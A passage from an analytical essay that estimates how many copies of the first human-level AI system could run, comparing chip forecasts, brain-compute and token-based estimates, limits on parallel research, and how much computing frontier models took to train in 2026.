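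The last method adjusts the others for a system that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. If it needed a thousand times as many, the chip method would give about 50,000 copies at human reading speed, and the brain method about 21,000. Assuming flat costs would still give 6 million.

The post contains several errors, but they don't change its results for 2030 by much. Its formula for the last method divides by capability per token when it should multiply, so a system a tenth as capable would have ten times the population. The post's table applies the term correctly. That table is described as using reading speed throughout, but its flat-cost column uses the highest rate. The printed ratio of GPT-4's training to running costs is a hundred times too low, though the populations calculated from it are correct. Two other tables skip 2033, so their figures labelled 2034 and 2035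 are for 2033 and 2034.

The overall averages are a bigger problem. The mean of all the estimates is 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. The post then multiplies these by 24, to get 67 billion and 1.5 billion, because AI does not sleep, several projects might succeed, and a developer could stop training. But the averages mix estimates for years from 2025 to the mid-2030s, when computing is thousands of times greater. The flat-cost method alone accounts for about 98% of the total behind the untrimmed mean, and the trimmed mean depends on how many rows each method has. The post recommends choosing a single year, which is a much better way to use its estimates.

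### Which input matters most

The table converts the forecasts to H100-equivalents, counting each H100 as 10^15 operations a second. Karnofsky's and Davidson's totals are spread over a year. The number of chips per copy for flat costs is calculated from the result.

| Forecast | Chips assumed | Chips per copy | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 32 million | 0.1 | Human | 317 million copies |
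| Davidson's illustration, 2023 | 32 trillion | 10 | Human | 3 trillion copies |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Serving chips of about 2027 | Cost per token stays flat | Human, soon 10× or more | About 100 million human-equivalents |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Training cluster of about 2027 | Not stated | 10–100× | Millions of copies |
| Course post for 2030: fixed ratio | 23 million | 3,000 | Human | 7,800 copies |
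| Course post for 2030: flat costs | 22 million | 0.004 | Human | 6.1 billion copies |
| Course post for 2030: brain | 22 million | 1 | Human | 22 million copies |
| Course post for 2030: chip speeds | 102 million | 5 | Human | 20 million copies |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 400,000 | 1.3 | 17× | 300,000 copies (5 million human-equivalents) |
| AI 2027, late 2027 | 1 million | 1 | 50× | 1 million copies (50 million human-equivalents) |

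The estimates differ mostly because they assume different amounts of computing per human-equivalent. Excluding Davidson's illustration, the stated numbers of chips differ by a factor of about 250, while the number of chips needed to do one person's work differs by a factor of about 800,000. Three of the 2030 methods assume practically the same cluster, and their results still differ by almost that much.

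The fixed ratio describes a model nobody would build, so it is reasonable to drop it. Applying the Chinchilla rule to the same training run gives 21 million copies, almost the same as the results of the brain and chip methods. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the chip method assumes over four times as much hardware. The remaining 300-fold gap, between roughly 20 million and 6 billion copies, is due to model size. The Chinchilla rule gives a 2030 model about 40 trillion parameters, while the flat-cost result implies about 135 billion active parameters, which is well within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.

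The assumed rate at which a person produces words also matters, though less. Replacing Davidson's ten words a second with average typing speed raises any token-based count more than elevenfold. AI 2027's 50 million human-equivalents would become about 400 million at Aschenbrenner's rate, with the same chips and model.

### How the inputs have held up

The chip forecasts have been fairly accurate. Dean projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used probably under 4 million. These companies used 20–30% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of at most 13 to 20 million, so Dean's figure was about right or somewhat high. He expected the stock to grow 2.2-fold in 2026, a little slower than the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has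 since reported.

Forecasts of spending and electricity use also suggest a large fleet by 2027. Dean predicted that the leading company would have about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the low double digits of gigawatts, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, while Dean had projected $30 to $40 billion for the leading company.

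Training runs have fallen behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading company completes a run of 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026, four times the size of the one before. That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but stressed that this was very uncertain. They estimated that progress across all their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that figure to about 75% in July. The course post assumed much smaller runs, 2.4 × 10^26 operations for 2025 and 9.7 × 10^26 for 2026, so actual runs have fallen less far short of its assumptions.

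Karnofsky and Amodei both infer how many chips a developer has from the size of its training run. Their forecasts will be too low if companies keep buying chips at the current pace without making their training runs much larger. Dean counted the chips separately, but he based his 10-trillion-parameter model on a training run about a thousand times the size of GPT-4's. A human-level model from a smaller run would probably have fewer parameters, so the same chips could run more copies of it, unless it had to produce many more tokens for each task.

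The AI Futures Project revised its dates repeatedly in 2026. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI to make a company's human researchers unnecessary at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

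At the current growth rate, if the first human-level system arrives eighteen months earlier, only about a quarter as much hardware will be available at the start. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing is needed to match one person. The earlier date also makes Dean's chip totals for 2027 relevant again. He expected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which could run about 100 million copies at his late-2027 rate of about one copy per H100-equivalent. That is within Epoch AI's range for the number of frontier agents that chips shipped through 2027 could run.

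## How much computing does the work of one person?

To turn a number of chips into a number of workers, forecasters have to decide how much computing matches one person. They can estimate the computing power of the human brain, count the words a person speaks, reads or thinks in a day, or measure how much text a model needs for tasks that people have also done. In October 2025, Epoch AI applied all three methods to OpenAI's chips and got estimates ranging from about 100,000 workers to 80 million.

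Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for serving its users, which could perform about 10^25 useful operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage was near the lower end of that range. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who build OpenAI's models into their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

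### Comparing chips with the brain

The most widely used figure for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of one H100. It comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the figure.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals passing between brain cells, or neurons. Neurons send electrical spikes to one another across connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries between one spike every ten seconds and one every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each spike at each synapse. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

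Carlsmith's other methods served mostly as checks. In one, he scaled up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. In another, he used the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate the most computing it could be doing. The last, which he discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain moves around. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

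Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing is enough assumes that somebody has written the right software, which he warned may be very hard, and that the computer has sufficient memory. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him tended to favor low estimates.

Cotra's estimate of 10^16 for a transformative model includes an extra factor of ten, based on her judgement of how sophisticated AI designs were in 2020 compared with the brain. She expected such a model to have around 300 trillion parameters, at least a thousand times as many as GPT-5 probably uses for each token.

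Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued for a lower estimate. He reworked Carlsmith's calculation with at most 10^14 spikes through synapses a second and one operation for each, and called the resulting 10^14 operations a second "more than enough". His main reason is that a computer does not have to imitate neurons to do what they do. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100 on these grounds, though he admits he has no justification for that particular number.

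He later added an example from video games. A 1990 Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a PC a thousand times as fast. Less faithful versions had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes put a 75% chance on a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 being able to run a human-level system at human speed. But his estimate assumes an algorithm that nobody has invented yet and a few years of work to make it efficient, so it is a poor guide to the first human-level system.

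At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They start from the lower figures of 10^15 or 10^16 and make two corrections, which together multiply them by 100,000. The first is a factor of 1,000, because a 2021 experiment needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one real neuron. For the second, they argue that a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire, so counting only its spikes leaves out most of its computing. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second but averages about one, so they multiply by another 100.

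Both corrections measure how much computing it takes to imitate a neuron, so Byrnes's calculator argument applies to them directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept part of this argument. They gave an 80% chance that a human-level system would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computing than a brain. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the computing needed by a human-level system five years after the first one was 3 × 10^17.

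Today's models can do some skilled work with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about eight tokens a second. At that speed, GPT-5 performs between 10^12 and 5 × 10^12 operations a second, which is hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's figure and at least 20 million times less than 10^20. Yet GPT-5 can complete programming tasks that take a person an hour. This comparison doesn't show how much computing would be needed for the tasks GPT-5 fails at.

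OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10^20 a second. Dividing by each estimate of the brain gives the following numbers of workers, all of them running day and night:

| Operations per second for one person | Workers on OpenAI's serving chips |
|---|---|
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 1.2 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 120,000 |
| 10^16 (Cotra) | 12,000 |
| 3 × 10^17 (Metaculus median) | 390 |
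| 10^20 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | 1 |
| 10^21 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | 0.1 |

Epoch AI rounds the second row to 100,000. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right, all the chips OpenAI used to serve hundreds of millions of people could do the work of at most one person.

### Comparing tokens with words

Language models and people both produce words, so they can be compared more directly by counting words, but it is hard to decide which human words to count. Cotra's report gives about 2.5 words a second for speaking, 4 for reading and slightly more than one for good typing. Epoch AI argued that people think far more than they speak or write, and used an estimate of 380 words a minute for silent thought. That is about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, and dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives the 80 million workers.

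The table repeats the division with other human speeds, including the ten words a second that Davidson and AI 2027 used for thinking.

| Human activity | Words per second | Tokens in eight hours | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 0.9 | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 96,000 | 200 million |
| Reading | 4 | 154,000 | 120 million |
| Thinking, lower estimate | 6.3 | 243,000 | 80 million |
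| Thinking, higher estimate | 10 | 384,000 | 50 million |

The choice of human speed changes the answer nearly twelvefold. Typing speed gives the most workers because it counts only the finished text a person produces, while a model's tokens also include notes, false starts and checking. Thinking speed is the fairer comparison, though much human thought is not in words. An engineer, for example, may take in at a glance a drawing that would take pages to describe.

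A more serious weakness is that the amount of work a token represents can vary. OpenAI reported that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. If 240,000 tokens always equalled one day of human work, the amount of work AI did for the median research user would have grown 56-fold in seven months. Some of the increase must be extra work, since people were handing over bigger jobs, but nobody at OpenAI suggests that research output rose by nearly that much.

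### Comparing models and people on the same tasks

The third approach compares how many tokens an AI system uses on a task with how long the same task takes a person. METR has a set of software tasks and knows roughly how long each takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

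A person thinking at Epoch AI's rate gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 therefore needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person to get the same thing done. Some forecasters express this as capability per token, meaning the number of tokens a person would think through to do a task, divided by the number the model uses. The number of workers is then

**human-equivalents = tokens per second × capability per token ÷ human tokens per second**

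GPT-5's capability per token was between 0.03 and 0.3 on METR's tasks, but the value depends heavily on the task. It is above one for translation, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use to think the text through. It is zero for any task the model fails however long it runs, and no number of chips can do one person's work on such a task.

Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that the model can already do. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and a model can do nine of them. Even with a million copies of the model, a person would still have to do the tenth. Epoch AI therefore warned that its result did not mean that OpenAI could replace that many employees.

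Epoch AI combined an estimate based on thinking speed with one based on METR's software tasks, because the value of a token varies so much from task to task that it did not want to rely on either alone. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The article describes the 100,000 workers from the brain method as about 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but the correct ratio is 70. The two figures also assume different working hours, eight a day for the 7 million people and twenty-four for the 100,000 brains. If the brains also worked eight-hour days, the same chips could supply about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to about twentyfold.

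Working hours also matter when comparing Epoch AI's result with the forecasts in the previous section, because most of those count copies running at the same moment. Seven million people working eight hours a day are equivalent to about 2.3 million working around the clock. Dividing 480,000 H100-equivalents by 2.3 million gives a median of about a fifth of a chip per human-equivalent, with a 90% interval of 0.005 to 3.6 chips. The median is close to the figure Karnofsky assumed in 2022 for quite different reasons.

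Of the three approaches, the task comparison comes closest to measuring work, because it starts from something a person would otherwise have had to do. But METR's tasks are all software tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and much office work has neither. The comparison also becomes more expensive as models take on longer jobs, because someone has to find out how long a skilled person takes to do a job that lasts weeks.

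Token counts also leave out the human help that a model needs during a task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how its own researchers use AI agents, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Capability per token will also change. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips explain some of the drop, and models that need fewer or cheaper tokens explain much of the rest. So the computing needed to match one person on a given task can shrink a great deal within a year. But the first human-level system will do some tasks that no earlier model could, and those may take an enormous number of tokens at first.

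### Do the workers add up?

Seven million human-equivalents could do the work of seven million employees if the work divides into separate tasks. Twice as many copies can translate twice as many documents or answer twice as many customers, because no copy has to wait for another. Research does not scale this way, and many forecasters expect the first human-level systems to be used for AI research.

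In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with bread production. A second bread factory produces more bread, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value, because two descriptions of a new algorithm are no more useful than one.

In economists' usual models of research, doubling the number of researchers may raise the rate of progress by much less than double, but each further doubling raises it by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell thinks this is implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, its productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers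 or the means of dividing and coordinating their work, so at any given moment, adding researchers beyond a certain number contributes nothing.

Trammell sees two obstacles in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one. Second, a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on who does what. Copies of one model would find this especially hard because they share the same biases. He remarks that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

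However, copies start with identical knowledge and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when machines take over from people, perhaps all at once. He does not estimate the ceiling, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some indication. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time, so this figure measures how many copies were running, not how much human work they did. Counting tokens would give a very different number. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. At $40 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 output, $600 would buy 15 million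 tokens, or more than 60 days of human thinking at Epoch AI's rate.

OpenAI wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with either of these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing than the year before, so the increase was not due to the agents alone.

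Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR (2026) listed possible reasons in a July note. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Engineers may also be producing a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write before, some of them simply because they enjoy it, and this code may be worth only 5–20% as much as their normal code.

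The best evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

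METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from accelerating further, which counts against the idea that Anthropic is already near Trammell's ceiling. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

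How much extra labour does a doubling of progress represent? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding. Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to

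**labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5**

With the same computing, doubling progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra settled on roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff had said about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He uses a similar equation, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. With computing held fixed, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, the same figure that METR had guessed in July. But a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. If Anthropic doubled that computing too, doubling progress would take only twice the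 labour. Depending on the assumptions, the same observed doubling could mean that the research staff is twice or ten times as productive.

To explain the tenfold figure, Cotra asks readers to imagine that every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold productivity gain as employees getting four hours of work out of every hour. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would achieve less, because a team of ten people does not get through ten times as much work as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired. If she is right, a forecast of the initial population that counts one copy running at ten times human speed as ten human-equivalents understates what that copy could do for research.

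The disagreement is much wider for large populations. Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier labs combined employ around 10,000 people. Adding 7 million human-equivalents able to do the whole job would give them about 700 times as much labour. Tadepalli's equation implies that algorithms would then improve about 37 times as fast, even with no extra computing for experiments. Trammell thinks nobody can extend the equation that far, and that most of the 7 million might have nothing useful to do. He suggests an experiment that could locate the limit. Larger and larger groups of agents would work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time. The experiment would look for the group size at which added agents mostly repeat work that others have already done.

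## Will the first human-level system take a very large amount of computing to train?

If training the first human-level system takes a huge cluster, its developer will have the chips to run many copies afterwards, and few other organisations will be able to build such a system. If a few hundred chips are enough, neither is guaranteed. Trends since 2020 suggest it will take a huge cluster, but what developers disclosed in late 2026 makes the cluster's size much less certain.

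### The argument from trends

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers have used more chips at once, better chips and longer runs. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. That is close to the 1.49-fold annual gain that Epoch AI measures in AI chips' performance per dollar.

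Models trained with more computing tend to do better on benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats training computing as a useful proxy for capability. The first human-level system will have to be more capable than earlier models, so on this reasoning it will come from one of the largest training runs of its time. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run of 2030 uses a cluster that costs $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, where AI disappoints and investment levels off, the cluster costs $30 billion.

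Longer training runs will not provide much more of the growth in training compute. They have contributed about a third of it since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. After that, runs that use more compute will need more or faster chips.

The trend argument implies that the first human-level system will come from a training run that is large for its year, but it does not determine how many operations that run will use. It also depends on the most capable models being the ones trained with the most computing, which became doubtful in 2026.

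### What recent models took

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so most figures are outside estimates. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 operations. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s, the chips Nvidia sold before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 30% of their maximum speed, which is normal for training.

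Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated took more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI also estimated that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that month, cost about $400 million.

At fivefold annual growth from Grok 3, the largest training runs would have reached at least 2 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. But that month Anthropic revealed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credited rapid algorithmic progress. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took considerably less.

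"Most" allows for larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about training runs, wrote that Anthropic's biggest models, including Fable, probably took more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0. He guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model, whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

Other companies may need more computing than Anthropic for the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

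The table converts these figures into chips and dollars, assuming that every run lasts 100 days on H100s at 30% of their maximum speed. The price of $3.75 per H100-hour comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where Byrnes mentioned in 2023 that eight A100s rented for less than $10 an hour.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 100 days | Cost at 2023 rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
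| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 7,700 | $70 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 39,000 | $350 million |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 116,000 | $1 billion |
| Anthropic's delayed larger model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 580,000 | $5.2 billion |

The dollar figures are probably too high for 2026, because a dollar now buys more chip performance. The chip counts are more reliable. A cluster of 39,000 H100s is beyond most organisations, but it is only about 1% of the computing that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used at the end of 2025.

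If human-level AI arrives in 2027 and comes from models like these, its final training run will probably take between 10^26 and a few times 10^27 operations. That is much less than the 2 × 10^29 in the course post's forecast for 2030, or the 10^30 that Karnofsky assumed in 2022.

### How fast algorithms reduce the requirement

Algorithmic progress here means reaching the same capability with less training computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^26 in a year and 3 × 10^25 in two. An older estimate of threefold a year used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

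Measuring how fast other developers catch up gives much higher estimates. This method takes a score that a model has already achieved and tracks the least training computing any later model needed to match it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it gives a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, depending on how one averages across scores. Results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so none of them deserves much trust.

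Catch-up rates are also the wrong measure for the first system at a new level. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a stronger one's answers, but the first human-level system will have no stronger model to learn from. Some later models also do well partly because their developers tuned them for the benchmarks, or because they compute for longer on each question, which moves some of the computing from training to running. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon a second developer could build a human-level system with much less computing.

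Small experiments give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's best-known open training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Together these make about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many improvements only help at a larger scale.

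Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm can help large training runs more than small ones. "Mixture of experts", a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a small cluster would gain little from it and might discard it. So algorithmic progress can reduce the computing needed for the largest runs without helping small developers nearly as much.

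### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on prediction is key to understanding advances in AI.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to compute it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model gives a probability to each actual next token in a text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%.

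OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing should slow the fall. Either OpenAI's training runs suddenly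 grew much faster, its methods improved much faster, or both.

The published record plots loss against dates, so we can't use it to separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. If the newest models used only slightly more computing than GPT-4.5, better algorithms would explain most of the fall in loss. If they used twenty times as much, the trend argument would look much stronger.

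gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR left out an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have trained several larger models in quick succession on hardware it already had. This fits the timing well. It would also mean that the steep part of the curve is a one-off recovery, at least in part, and a poor guide to how fast the computing requirement will fall in 2027.

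The measurements may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but accepts the possibility.

The evidence is clearer for the years before 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason.

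The same pattern appears in Anthropic's data. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, for openly released reasoning models, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best open models.

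Developers can therefore make a model much more capable without a bigger pretraining run, though reinforcement learning uses computing too. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 is better evidence that training can take relatively little computing, since it covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### The final run and the research programme

A final training run costs far less than the research behind it. Researchers first have to test many methods, most of which fail. They also generate training data and train series of smaller models to predict how a large one will perform. Final runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 (see the section on training clusters). If GPT-4.5's run cost $400 million, the total budget for research computing must have been at least $4 billion.

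Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending in January 2026 as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared it with the estimated cost of training their published models and found that they too spent much more of their research computing budgets on experiments than on final runs, even though both can copy a good deal from the leaders.

Frontier AI companies spend much more. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. At the rental price used in the table, $4.1 billion would pay for nearly twelve training runs of 10^26 operations. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including computing to serve customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per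 year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. This is consistent with OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, which is roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's count.

The evidence that a giant fleet is needed is now much stronger for the whole research programme than for the final training run. An organisation that already had the right code, data and settings could train a model at Anthropic's 10^26 limit on about 39,000 H100s. As far as the public record shows, nobody has produced a frontier model from scratch with a research fleet of that size. MiniMax and Z.ai use far less computing than OpenAI, but they follow methods that richer companies have already tried.

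AI might reduce the cost of the programme by doing the research. McCandlish expects that as AI does more of the work on algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. But AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a leading company would probably want a larger fleet of chips.

A large programme also means a large initial population, however much computing the final training run takes. If a developer has a million H100-equivalents and trains its model on 39,000 of them, the whole fleet can run about 26 times as many copies as the training cluster can.

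### Could a different kind of algorithm be cheap to train?

People learn with far less computing than language models do, if the usual estimates of the brain's computing speed are about right. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years (9.5 × 10^8 seconds). That is a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took and a hundredth of Anthropic's 10^26 limit. Under the table's assumptions, about 390 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days for $3.5 million.

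The result depends directly on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 operations a second gives 10^23 operations over the thirty years. The top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 a second, gives 10^26, which is no more than some of today's models take to train. Only the highest estimates, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10^20 a second, which gives 10^29, imply a training run that no developer could manage soon.

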